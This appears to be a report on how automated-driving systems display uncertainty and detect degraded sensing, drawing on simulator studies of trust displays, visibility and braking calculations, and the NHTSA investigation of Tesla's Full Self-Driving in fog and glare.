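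The display also seems to have encouraged some drivers to act early. In traffic, drivers with the display took over before the hardest braking eight times, while those without it did so twice. However, the two groups did not differ significantly in their overall split between safe and unsafe interventions.

The display did not seem to take attention away from the other task. On the rain drives, people with the display began answering the restaurant questions after 2.9 seconds on average, compared with 4.1 seconds for those without it, and were just as accurate. The difference was similar in traffic but fell just short of significance. But this task involved only listening and speaking. A driver reading messages on a phone would have to look away from the phone to see the display, and looking at either would take their eyes off the road.

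The experiment had 44 failures in 20 minutes, far more than any real car would produce. Seppelt and Lee think it may understate the display's benefit, since drivers who rarely see a failure depend on the system more and watch it less. They may be right, but a driver may also stop looking at a display that has shown nothing unusual for months.

### Why it did not help in the rain

The display made no significant difference to how quickly drivers braked or how close they got during the condition-based failures in rain. One reason is that both groups together braked in response to only 46 sensor failures, because the radar failed only while the cruise control was on and drivers tended to keep it off in the rain.

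Many drivers switched the automation off well before they had to. Seppelt and Lee sorted 163 interventions by urgency. Of the 74 interventions on the rain drives, 37 were early presses of the "Off" button, with plenty of room and almost no risk of collision. Most of these came when the rain averaged only about a quarter of its full intensity. These drivers already had a good cue, since they could see and hear the rain.

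The display's design may also be to blame. Seppelt and Lee concluded that the fading colour was a poor cue and hid the more important one, the freezing of the shape. But a working shape also barely moves when the cruise control is holding a steady gap, so a driver who glances down can't tell a steady gap from a lost signal. During a failure, the car sped up towards 55 mph while the shape still showed the old, longer gap. The longest failure lasted more than five seconds. Removing the shape or crossing it out would at least have made a lost signal look different from normal driving.

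The simulation also gave drivers with the display an unrealistic advantage when they took over. The radar never failed with the cruise control off, so the shape on their display never froze. A real radar would not recover just because the driver had switched off the cruise control. At the height of the storm, drivers could see only 10 metres ahead, while a headway of 1.5 seconds at 55 mph is about 37 metres, so the display could show them a car that they couldn't see through the windscreen.

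### Reliance that recovers late

In each period of rain or heavy traffic, the failures got worse up to a midpoint and then eased off in the same steps. This let Seppelt and Lee compare how much drivers used the cruise control at the same level of reliability before and after the worst point. Drivers used it significantly less afterwards, in both rain and traffic. Their reliance fell with reliability but was slow to rise again, a pattern called hysteresis.

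The students in Hutchinson and colleagues' experiments also kept underrating an aid after it had improved. Drivers have further reasons to be slow to resume using cruise control. It doesn't switch itself back on, and while it is off they see no evidence that it would now work. They also can't be sure that the rain has passed its peak.

Some delay is sensible, because switching the automation on too early risks another failure, while waiting only adds a few minutes of ordinary driving. Part of the effect may also come from the fixed order, since the second half always followed a first half in which drivers had experienced a series of failures.

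A confidence display might shorten the delay by showing that the radar is tracking the car ahead steadily again. The colour of the yellow shape couldn't do this well because it changed with how hard it was raining, which drivers could judge for themselves.

### Seven bars, a face and a heartbeat

Three later simulator studies used cars that also steered themselves. This left drivers free to do other things, so the display had to bring their attention back to the road in time.

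Helldin and others (2013) had 59 drivers travel through simulated snow. One group saw a seven-bar scale in the instrument cluster showing the car's confidence in its ability to drive itself. Kunze (2019), in *Enhancing User Experience and Safety in the Context of Automated Driving*, reports that the drivers who saw the scale could look away from the road for longer, yet took over faster and trusted the automation less than the others.

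In *Improving the Driver-Automation Interaction*, Beller, Heesen and Vollrath (2013) varied the automation's reliability between high and low while drivers did other tasks. One group saw a stylised face with an uncertain expression whenever the situation was unclear. When the automation failed, these drivers kept a longer time to collision than the other group. They also seemed more aware of the situation and knew more about the system's fallibility, yet they trusted it more.

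In *Automation Transparency*, Kunze, Summerskill and colleagues used fog to vary visibility. Thirty-four drivers searched for targets on a tablet while their car drove itself along a British motorway at 70 mph. Half of them had a display of a beating heart with its rate beside it. The rate was 50 beats per minute when visibility was above about a kilometre and rose in steps to 140 when visibility fell to about 90 metres. The screen also flashed red for half a second whenever the rate rose.

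The automation failed once, at the end of 20 minutes, in the thickest fog. An alert prompted the driver to take over seven seconds before the car would hit a stopped vehicle, with another vehicle passing on the right. At 70 mph, a car travels about 220 metres in seven seconds, more than twice as far as anyone could see. A driver who kept to that speed would have seen the stopped vehicle only about three seconds before hitting it, so what they already knew about the surrounding traffic mattered a great deal.

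| | With heartbeat | Without |
|---|---|---|
| Shortest time to collision | 2.8 s | 1.6 s |
| Strongest sideways acceleration | 1.6 m/s² | 2.5 m/s² |
| Time to first reaction | 2.1 s | 2.4 s |
| Questions about the traffic answered correctly | 68% | 49% |
| Effort, on a scale of 1 to 7 | 5.5 | 3.7 |

The drivers with the heartbeat took over more smoothly and with more room to spare. All the differences are statistically significant except the one in reaction time. The questions about the traffic came from a separate test partway through the drive, in which the simulator stopped without warning and the screens went blank.

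Among drivers shown the heartbeat, trust fell by about 16 points out of 100 for each step of thicker fog. Among those without it, trust hardly changed, although they could see the fog too. Many of Seppelt and Lee's drivers did react to the weather, switching off their cruise control at the first sign of rain, but they were watching the road and had seen the system fail repeatedly. The drivers in the fog study were busy with a tablet, and their car had driven without a fault until the emergency.

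The study doesn't show how much of the benefit came from the heartbeat. The red flash alone might have made people look up when the fog closed in, about 40 seconds before the emergency. The fog also predicted danger perfectly in this experiment, because the only failure came when it was thickest. On a real road, many journeys through fog would end without any failure, so drivers might learn to ignore the signal.

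### Why trust went both ways

The three studies agree that showing uncertainty helped drivers take over, although "better" meant faster with the bars and safer with the other two displays. They disagree about trust. The weather may explain part of this. Suppose drivers without a display trust a car at 70% in all weather, while those with one trust it at 85% on clear roads and 40% in bad weather. In a study that takes place entirely in bad weather, the display lowers trust by 30 points. If four-fifths of the drive is clear, average trust with the display is

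(0.8 × 85%) + (0.2 × 40%) = 76%,

and the display appears to raise it by 6 points. The figures are invented, but the snow drivers met bad conditions throughout, whereas Beller and colleagues' drivers met both high and low reliability. The heartbeat study supports only half of this explanation. Trust fell in fog as expected, but the display did not raise it on clear stretches.

The face may have raised trust simply because people tend to trust machines with human features more. Kunze and colleagues expected their heartbeat display to raise trust for the same reason. When it did not, they suggested that the effect depends on features people recognise at once, such as a face. If so, part of the higher trust is unrelated to what the car can do, and designers should be wary of it.

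Drivers may also have interpreted the trust ratings differently. The fog drivers rated how far they trusted the car "currently" to drive safely, which encourages a lower rating in thick fog. Someone rating a whole drive afterwards might give a high rating to a car that showed when it was less reliable, even if they would not have relied on it at those times.

The two displays also affected attention differently. The bars let people look away from the road for longer, whereas the heartbeat made them look at it more in the fog. Both could be improvements, because a good display should bring drivers closer to the right amount of attention. A driver who constantly watches the road for fear of a failure can watch less when the display shows that the automation is working well, but one absorbed in a tablet needs to watch more when it isn't.

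The higher effort in the heartbeat study doesn't necessarily conflict with the other two studies. Kunze and colleagues note that earlier work had not looked at the effects on workload. Effort was the only one of their six workload ratings to differ significantly. Drivers with the heartbeat reported no more frustration than the others, but they particularly disliked having to keep checking the display. A face that appears only in unclear situations should need less checking than a number that can change at any moment, but none of these studies compared the two.

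### What the eyes can spare

Before the emergency, drivers with the heartbeat display spent about 12% of their time looking at it, or seven seconds in every minute. At 70 mph, a car travels 31 metres every second. These drivers also solved fewer of the search tasks than the other group, even when visibility was good, which is a drawback if the automation is meant to give people time for other things.

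Designers can reduce the time drivers spend looking away from the road by making glances at the display shorter or unnecessary. A display near the driver's line of sight needs a shorter glance than one lower down in the centre of the car. Seppelt and Lee's screen, for example, was about 8 degrees to the side of the line of sight and 11 degrees below it.

Fading takes up no extra space, but it makes the display hardest to see when the driver most needs it. Seppelt and Lee suggest making the image coarser instead, as if it had too few pixels. Kunze describes experiments by Finger and Bisantz in which people could match coarsened icons to levels of uncertainty. They did about as well with these icons as with numbers, and sometimes better, but their task was to identify friendly and hostile objects, not to follow a car.

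A symbol is quick to read but usually has few levels. Kunze and colleagues rejected a range of facial expressions because people find small differences between expressions hard to tell apart. A number can have as many levels as the designer likes, but the driver has to know the scale. A driver who has forgotten that the scale runs from 50 to 140 can't interpret "110 beats per minute". The researchers also tied this number directly to the visibility, so it didn't measure the car's reliability. A real car would have to estimate its own uncertainty, which would introduce errors.

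The display can describe the system's state ("sensors degraded") or tell the driver what to do ("watch the road"). In a sorting test by Noah and others, also reviewed by Kunze, people found it easier to match state descriptions than instructions to the intended level of reliability. This favours state descriptions when the driver has time to think. A driver with two seconds left needs to know what to do, so the best wording may change as the danger gets closer.

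### Marking the road scene

An overlay shows the uncertainty on the driver's view of the road, for example by projecting a coloured outline onto the windscreen around each pedestrian the car has detected. The driver can keep watching the road and see which object the uncertainty concerns. If it concerns only a cyclist on the left, a single figure for the whole car, such as "80% confident", doesn't show the driver where to look.

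More detailed uncertainty displays take more effort to read. Kunze tested displays that showed separate uncertainties for different functions of the car and found that workload was a particular concern. In response, he designed an overlay and asked people to sort versions of it from low to high uncertainty. Changes in hue and moving patterns did best, as people liked them and sorted them consistently. Sorting pictures at leisure is much easier than noticing a change while doing something else, so this test can rule out confusing designs but can't show that a driver would react to a good one.

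A display may show uncertainty about where an object is going instead of what it is. In *Effects of Uncertain Trajectory Prediction Visualization in Highly Automated Vehicles*, Colley, Speidel and colleagues (2023) study how overlays showing this uncertainty affect trust, situation awareness and mental load. If six vehicles at a busy junction could each take three paths, an overlay that drew them all would cover the road with 18 lines, most of them wrong. Drawing only the most likely path for each vehicle would reduce the clutter but hide the uncertainty.

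An overlay cannot mark an object that the car has failed to detect, so in fog a driver might assume that an unmarked stretch of road is empty. Shading the area beyond the sensors' current range would help, provided that the car can determine where that range ends.

### Light, sound and vibration

Kunze also developed a peripheral display, which people can take in without looking straight at it. In a simulator, drivers glanced at it less often than at the heartbeat display and reported less effort, while the benefits for trust and driving remained. This is the most direct evidence that the extra effort came from how the heartbeat display showed uncertainty rather than from knowing about the uncertainty.

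Vibration in a seat or belt can signal uncertainty without occupying the driver's eyes. In tests of sound and vibration as uncertainty signals, people trusted the automation more and felt safer. They also spent less time on their other task in critical situations, so these signals, too, can draw attention to the road.

The weakness of vibration displays is that people notice changes in a vibration more easily than its level, and soon stop noticing a steady one. A driver who misses the change can't look back at it, as they could with a number on a screen. Cars may also use vibration for other purposes, such as lane-departure warnings, so a vibration that means "less certain" needs its own pattern. Vibration would probably work best alongside a screen, prompting the driver to look there for the details.

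Designers of these displays also have to decide what to do with doubtful detections. They can suppress everything below a certain level of confidence, so that the driver receives only signals that are probably right, or they can pass on the doubtful ones and mark them as such. Where researchers have compared the two, people performed better with the doubtful detections included. In poor visibility, they also liked this about as much as a system that was always sure and always accurate. Visibility plausibly matters because a vague hint that there may be a car on the left is a nuisance to a driver who can see the road well, but may be the only hint a driver gets in fog.

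### Force on the wheel

Some steering systems share control with the driver by turning the wheel gently towards the path they have chosen. A simple version applies a force of

force = k × c × (steering angle the system wants − present steering angle),

where k sets how firm the guidance is and c is the system's confidence, from 0 to 1. With c at 1 the driver feels a definite pull. At 0.3 the pull is less than a third as strong and easy to overrule. Owan and colleagues' robot arm shares control on the same principle.

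A steering wheel that gives drivers more control when the system's confidence is lower has an advantage over any screen, because drivers don't have to read that confidence and then decide how much to rely on the system. It also keeps their hands where they need to be in an emergency.

But the force depends on disagreement as well as on confidence. When the driver's steering angle matches the system's target, the difference in the formula is zero and the driver feels no force, whether c is 1 or 0.3. On a straight road, a system that had lost the lane markings would feel just like one that was working well. The driver would find out at the next bend, when the expected help didn't come. The method also requires the driver to hold the wheel, so it can't work in cars that allow hands-free driving. Those cars need to signal a change in confidence in a way that reaches a driver who is leaning back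 with a tablet.

### More than one drive

Drivers have good reason to look at a display when they first see it in a laboratory. Large and others (2019) tested what happens after a few days. According to Kunze, their participants made a simulated 30-minute commute on five consecutive days, in a car that let them do whatever they wanted during the drive. One group had a central screen that showed the state of each sensor in green, amber or red.

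When the emergency came on the fourth day, the group with the sensor screen was quicker to look at the road and put at least one hand on the wheel. This suggests that the display was still useful after three days of commuting, although looking up and holding the wheel are only the start of a safe takeover. Because the study included only one emergency, it can't show whether the benefit had shrunk since the first day.

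The benefit of an uncertainty display may shrink over time. Kunze and colleagues cite a study by Large and others in which people who had to monitor a visual uncertainty display for a long time missed changes in it. They also doubt that drivers would keep making the effort if the car continued to perform safely.

In 2025, Jansen, Colley and colleagues tested uncertainty displays using videos of real roads rather than a simulated environment. Fifty people watched videos of a morning and an evening commute on each of three days. The videos showed an automated car's uncertainty in detecting pedestrians, recognising vehicles and predicting what the pedestrians would do. The participants rated how safe they felt, how much they trusted the car and their mental workload. Repeated ratings can show whether people get used to a display or tire of it. But the participants didn't have to brake, so a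 display could be rated well and still leave a driver too slow to avoid a stopped car.

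## Detecting degraded performance and warning in time

A driver who has stopped looking at a confidence display will miss a change in it. Many systems therefore also have degradation detection, a function that monitors sensing or performance and may warn the driver, slow the car or shut the system down when either gets too poor. The designer has to decide in advance when conditions are bad enough to act, a decision that a continuous display leaves to the driver.

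### Signs of poor visibility

Software can look for poor visibility in a camera image by measuring contrast or the share of the image that glare has saturated. It can also track how far away it still detects lane markings and other vehicles. Alternatively, developers can train a network on images labelled "fog", "glare" or "dust" and have it score each new image.

All these methods use the same images as the object detector, so whatever hides a car may also hide the evidence that the detector is performing poorly. On an empty motorway in fog, the detector reports no vehicles ahead, just as it would in clear weather. If the farthest vehicle it finds is 80 metres away, fog may be hiding others beyond it, or there may be a gap in the traffic. Low contrast may come from mist or from a grey road under a grey sky.

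A different kind of sensor provides an independent check. If a radar is tracking a vehicle at 150 metres and the camera detects nothing there, the camera has probably lost range. A car with only cameras can compare them with one another, which may reveal a dirty lens but not fog that affects them all.

### How much time fog leaves

Suppose a car is travelling at 30 metres per second (67 mph) in fog, with 100 metres of visibility, and a stopped vehicle is ahead. Braking at 6 m/s² takes

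30² ÷ (2 × 6) = 75 metres.

That leaves 25 metres, which the car covers in about 0.8 seconds. A driver who needs two seconds to notice the vehicle and react will travel 60 metres before braking and hit it at about 20 metres per second (46 mph).

In general, the visibility needed is

v × t + v² ÷ (2a),

where v is speed, t is the time to notice and react, and a is the braking rate. With two seconds to react, the driver needs 135 metres. A warning triggered by the stopped vehicle itself can't provide this, because in 100 metres of visibility even instant detection leaves only 0.8 seconds. The warning has to respond to the visibility, before there is any obstacle to detect.

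If visibility falls steadily from 300 metres to 100 over a kilometre of road, a car travelling at 30 metres per second loses 6 metres of visibility every second. A warning at 200 metres gives the driver about 11 seconds before visibility drops below the 135 metres they need. A warning at 150 metres gives them only 2.5 seconds, so it comes too late if the software takes three seconds to confirm its reading.

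The driver also has to slow down in that time. At about 25 metres per second (55 mph), 100 metres is just enough for a two-second reaction. Low sun at the top of a hill can blind a camera suddenly, so a system would have to predict it, perhaps from a map and the sun's position.

### Choosing the threshold

Warning earlier means warning more often when there is no need. Suppose the software estimates visibility once a minute, with independent errors that follow a normal distribution with a standard deviation of 40 metres. The driver needs a warning at 180 metres but not at 300. (The figures are invented.)

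| Warn when the estimate is below | Chance of a warning at 180 m | Chance of a needless warning at 300 m | Needless warnings per hour at 300 m |
|---|---|---|---|
| 200 m | 69% | 0.6% | 0.4 |
| 250 m | 96% | 11% | 6 |

With the lower threshold, the first estimate at 180 metres fails to trigger a warning almost a third of the time. With the higher threshold, it nearly always triggers one, but a driver in harmless haze would get a false warning every ten minutes and might soon ignore the warnings. Averaging several estimates would reduce both errors, but would use up some of the seconds that the warning is meant to save.

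### The investigation of Tesla's Full Self-Driving

The US National Highway Traffic Safety Administration (NHTSA) is investigating whether the degradation detection system in Tesla's Full Self-Driving (FSD) warns drivers in time. FSD steers, brakes and accelerates using cameras alone, and the driver must supervise it throughout.

NHTSA opened a preliminary evaluation, PE24031, on 17 October 2024 after reports of four crashes. According to *Feds Question Using Tesla FSD in Fog or Sun Glare*, an article on CarComplaints.com, a Model Y struck and killed a pedestrian in one crash, and the other three involved Model 3s, with one alleged injury. The evaluation covered about 2.4 million vehicles. On 18 March 2026, NHTSA upgraded it to an engineering analysis, EA26002, which covers about 3.2 million vehicles. By then the agency had identified nine crashes, one of them fatal.

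The alleged defect in Tesla's FSD is that its degradation detection system fails to detect a degraded state in poor visibility and to warn the driver appropriately. NHTSA has not formally determined that the vehicles have a safety defect, and its findings so far, which it says raise concerns, are about particular crashes. In its closing summary of the preliminary evaluation, NHTSA's *FSD Collisions in Reduced Roadway Visibility Conditions* (2026) reports that in the crashes reviewed, FSD did not detect common conditions that impaired its cameras, or gave no alert until immediately before the crash. Tesla's responses revealed additional crashes in similar conditions where the system missed the degradation or warned too late for the driver to react. In each of those, FSD had also lost track of a vehicle ahead or never detected it.

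Tesla introduced degradation detection when it began to drop radar in mid-2021. The fatal crash happened on 28 November 2023, and Tesla submitted its report to NHTSA on 27 June 2024. The next day it began developing an update to the detection system. Tesla's own analysis was that the update, if installed at the time, might have affected, though not necessarily prevented, three of the nine crashes. This implies that it would have made no difference to the other six.

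When NHTSA opened the engineering analysis, it did not know when Tesla had released the update or which vehicles had it. Its opening summary, also titled *FSD Collisions in Reduced Roadway Visibility Conditions* (2026), extends the concern to the original and updated systems. It also lists six more recent incidents that may be related for investigators to analyse.

In a letter of 2 July 2026, NHTSA's *Information Request ID EA26002-01* (2026), the agency asks Tesla for the intervals on which the fog example depends:

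- from when an obscured view first appears to when the system recognises it
- from detection to the driver's alert
- from the alert to disengagement

NHTSA also asks which conditions the system can't recognise, how far it can detect objects in fog, smoke and glare, and what confidence threshold triggers each alert. It asks whether Tesla's changes to reduce false detections and needless braking in poor visibility made the system miss more, which is the trade-off in the threshold table.

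NHTSA also asks Tesla why it changed the "FSD Degraded" alert from red to yellow and removed its chime in 2024, and requests any safety studies. A milder alert could be a sensible response to frequent false warnings, but a driver who is looking away from the screen may miss a silent one. The letter raises the possibilities that drivers in the nine crashes did not know that conditions had impaired FSD, or did not know that they were responsible for intervening, but NHTSA does not claim to have established either. It also asks about 15 public statements by Tesla that might affect drivers' expectations, including a post that FSD "can drive in whiteout conditions".

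### What the crash records leave out

NHTSA believes it may not have a full count of the crashes. Tesla told the agency that limits in its internal data and labelling had prevented it from uniformly identifying and analysing crashes with FSD engaged. Late reporting is a separate problem. In *Information Request ID AQ25002-01* (2025), a letter to Tesla as part of an audit of its crash reporting, NHTSA refers to numerous reports about crashes that had happened several months or more earlier.

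Redactions in the federal records leave the public with less information than NHTSA has, a problem Hill and Parkinson (2026) raise in *Tesla Autopilot or FSD engaged in three more fatal crashes*. The three crashes they report shouldn't be added to the nine in the visibility investigation without evidence that poor visibility played a part.

Even a complete list of crashes would not show how often the warning fails, because when FSD warns a driver about fog in time and the driver slows down, there is usually no crash to report. Nine crashes could come from a system that misses most fog or from one that misses very little. NHTSA has asked for Tesla's monthly mileage in each driving mode, but that would not separate miles in fog from miles in sunshine. Calculating a failure rate would require a record of every time visibility became poor, including the times when there was no crash.

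### Tesla's position and the state of the case

Tesla did not immediately respond to a request for comment when NHTSA upgraded the investigation, Newsday reported. Its public case for relying on cameras comes mostly from its chief executive, Elon Musk. In a post quoted in Jalopnik's *NHTSA Steps Up Investigation Into Tesla FSD In Low Visibility Conditions*, Musk argued that Tesla's vision software had become so good that radar only added noise, and that cameras should be enough because people drive with their eyes. In private messages quoted in Electrek's *NHTSA targets Tesla’s ‘Radar Saves Us’ document in FSD crash probe* (2026), he accepted that cameras with high-resolution radar would be better than cameras alone, but claimed that no such radar existed, which Electrek disputes.

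A radar that adds noise to the combined picture could still show that the cameras had lost range. So even if Musk is right that a poor radar makes object detection worse, his argument doesn't settle whether cameras can monitor themselves. Human drivers, who also rely on sight, have trouble in fog too and need to slow down.

Tesla claimed in April 2025 that "direct photon counting", a new way of processing camera data, eliminated the degradation that glare causes. This might help with some of the crashes. Fog and dust are a different problem because they scatter light before it reaches the camera. In November 2026, the Turkish newspaper Sözcü reported in *Tesla yeni yazılımını tanıttı* that Tesla had begun releasing version 15 of FSD, which is meant to adapt better to bad weather. It also has a quiet mode with fewer visual and audible notifications. If that mode covers degradation alerts,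 they would be even easier to miss.

NHTSA has also asked for material related to "Radar Saves Us", an internal document that Tesla submitted during the preliminary evaluation. The agency considers the document relevant to what Tesla understood about the limits of a camera-only system. Electrek infers from the title that it shows radar catching hazards that cameras miss, but acknowledges that the contents are unknown.

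Tesla's answers to NHTSA's 24 requests were originally due on 12 August 2026. NHTSA's *Memo Granting IR Response Extension Request for EA26002-01* (2026) extended the deadline to 23 September for eight of them, including those on "Radar Saves Us", the individual crashes and the driver alerts. The questions about detection and warning times kept the August deadline. Digital Trends' *Five years, 2 million recalls, still hitting police cars*, written after a crash in October 2026, describes the investigation as still under way. As of December 2026 it appears to remain open, with no defect determination or recall.

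### Messages about heavy rain

A warning can also come from outside the car. A roadside weather station doesn't depend on the car's cameras, so it could report fog or rain that the car has failed to detect, even before the car reaches it.

The US Federal Highway Administration (FHWA) tested how 80 drivers on a closed track responded to rain messages (*Cooperative Driving Automation Alerts During Rainy Weather Conditions*, 2024). Sprinklers on the test car sprayed its windows and mirrors, and a water truck wetted the road. Half the drivers had adaptive cruise control. All followed a researcher's car at 30 and 40 mph. They received no message, a spoken warning of low visibility and a slippery road, two warning signs on a tablet, or both the spoken warning and the signs.

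The messages hardly changed how people drove. Average speeds differed by less than 0.3 mph between message types and following distances by less than 4 feet, and neither difference was statistically significant. At 40 mph, drivers who got both messages varied their braking more than those who got none (p = 0.04). But three kinds of message, four driving measures and two speeds make 24 such comparisons, and about one would reach that level by chance.

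Drivers rated the messages 4.2 out of 5 for usefulness, although 27% ranked having no message first. FHWA calls the messages effective, mainly because they conveyed information without disrupting anyone's driving. That is a weak test, because a warning should make people slow down or leave more room when they need to.

The drivers had little chance to do so in the experiment. They had instructions to follow a car that kept to the speed limit, and they could see the water on the windscreen for themselves. A message may be more useful to a driver who is still in sunshine a kilometre before the storm. It would also need to mention the automation, since a driver can't tell from "slippery road ahead" that the cruise control may lose track of the car in front.

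### Prompts after a mistaken choice

Another approach is to monitor operators' decisions and warn them only when they rely on the automation too much or too little. Okamura and Yamada (2020), in *Calibrating Trust in Autonomous Systems in a Dynamic Environment*, tested this online with 70 people who used a simulated drone to inspect roads for potholes. At each of 24 checkpoints, participants chose between using the drone's automatic inspection and inspecting the road themselves.

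The automatic inspection was right 88% of the time in good weather and 50% in a thunderstorm. In a separate test, people working without it were right 83% of the time in good weather and 79% in a thunderstorm, so the better choice was automatic inspection in good weather and manual inspection in the storm. All participants could see a continuous indicator of the automation's reliability. Some also got a prompt, "This choice might not be a good idea", when they made the worse choice and had done so at least once in the previous two checkpoints.

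The weather changed every eight checkpoints. The table shows how often people chose to inspect manually:

| Group | First period | Second period | Third period |
|---|---|---|---|
| Good, storm, good: indicator only | 23% | 28% | 26% |
| Good, storm, good: with prompts | 19% | 50% | 22% |
| Storm, good, storm: indicator only | 46% | 32% | 63% |
| Storm, good, storm: with prompts | 45% | 22% | 71% |

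When the storm came in the second period, people who had only the indicator barely changed their behaviour, even though it showed the drop in reliability. Those who also received prompts switched to manual inspection much more often. Okamura and Yamada suggest that people who already trust a system too much need a new trigger to reconsider, which a constant display doesn't provide.

The evidence for this is weaker than it appears. Okamura and Yamada tested for changes within each group but did not directly compare the groups with and without prompts. In the storm that followed good weather, the groups differed by 22 percentage points, which is only about twice the standard error of the difference, with 17 people in one group and 18 in the other. Even with prompts, participants in that storm chose the automatic inspection half the time, although it was no better than chance.

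The method also requires the system to detect when its reliability has fallen below the person's. In the experiment, the researchers set the reliability themselves, but a car whose software has failed to detect fog would calculate that the driver was right to leave it in control, and would give no prompt. Waiting for two mistaken choices before prompting is reasonable for potholes, but on a foggy motorway the first mistake could cause a crash.

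### Warning, slowing down or refusing to operate

Regulators outside the United States base their requirements for a system at its limits on the driver's role. UN Regulation 157 covers automated lane keeping, which allows the driver to stop watching the road. The manufacturer must have ways to detect conditions that shorten the sensors' range and compensate for them, for example by preventing the system from starting, reducing speed or returning control to the driver. When the system reaches a limit it could not plan for, it must ask the driver to take over as soon as it detects the problem. If the driver doesn't respond, the system must start a manoeuvre to minimise the risk, normally no sooner than 10 seconds after the request.

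At 30 metres per second, a car travels 300 metres in those 10 seconds. If visibility is 100 metres, the system has to slow down enough while it waits to be able to stop for anything that appears in the fog.

UN Regulation 171 covers systems that assist a driver who remains responsible, as FSD does. The manufacturer must define the system's boundaries. When the system detects that it has reached one, it must inform the driver and end its assistance in a way the driver can control. Both regulations depend on the system detecting the limit. Neither applies in the United States, where manufacturers certify their own vehicles and NHTSA can investigate defects afterwards.

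If the automation doesn't switch on in fog, there is no sudden handover because the driver is already in control. A false alarm at this stage only inconveniences the driver, so designers can set a cautious threshold. Shutting down mid-drive is riskier. It may leave a driver who was looking elsewhere with less than a second to react, and the driver may be worse than the automation at detecting hazards in the same fog. A warning keeps the automation's help but achieves nothing if the driver misses it. Slowing the car while warning the driver reduces the harm if the driver reacts late or misses the warning, though a car that slows sharply for fog that isn't there may be hit from behind.
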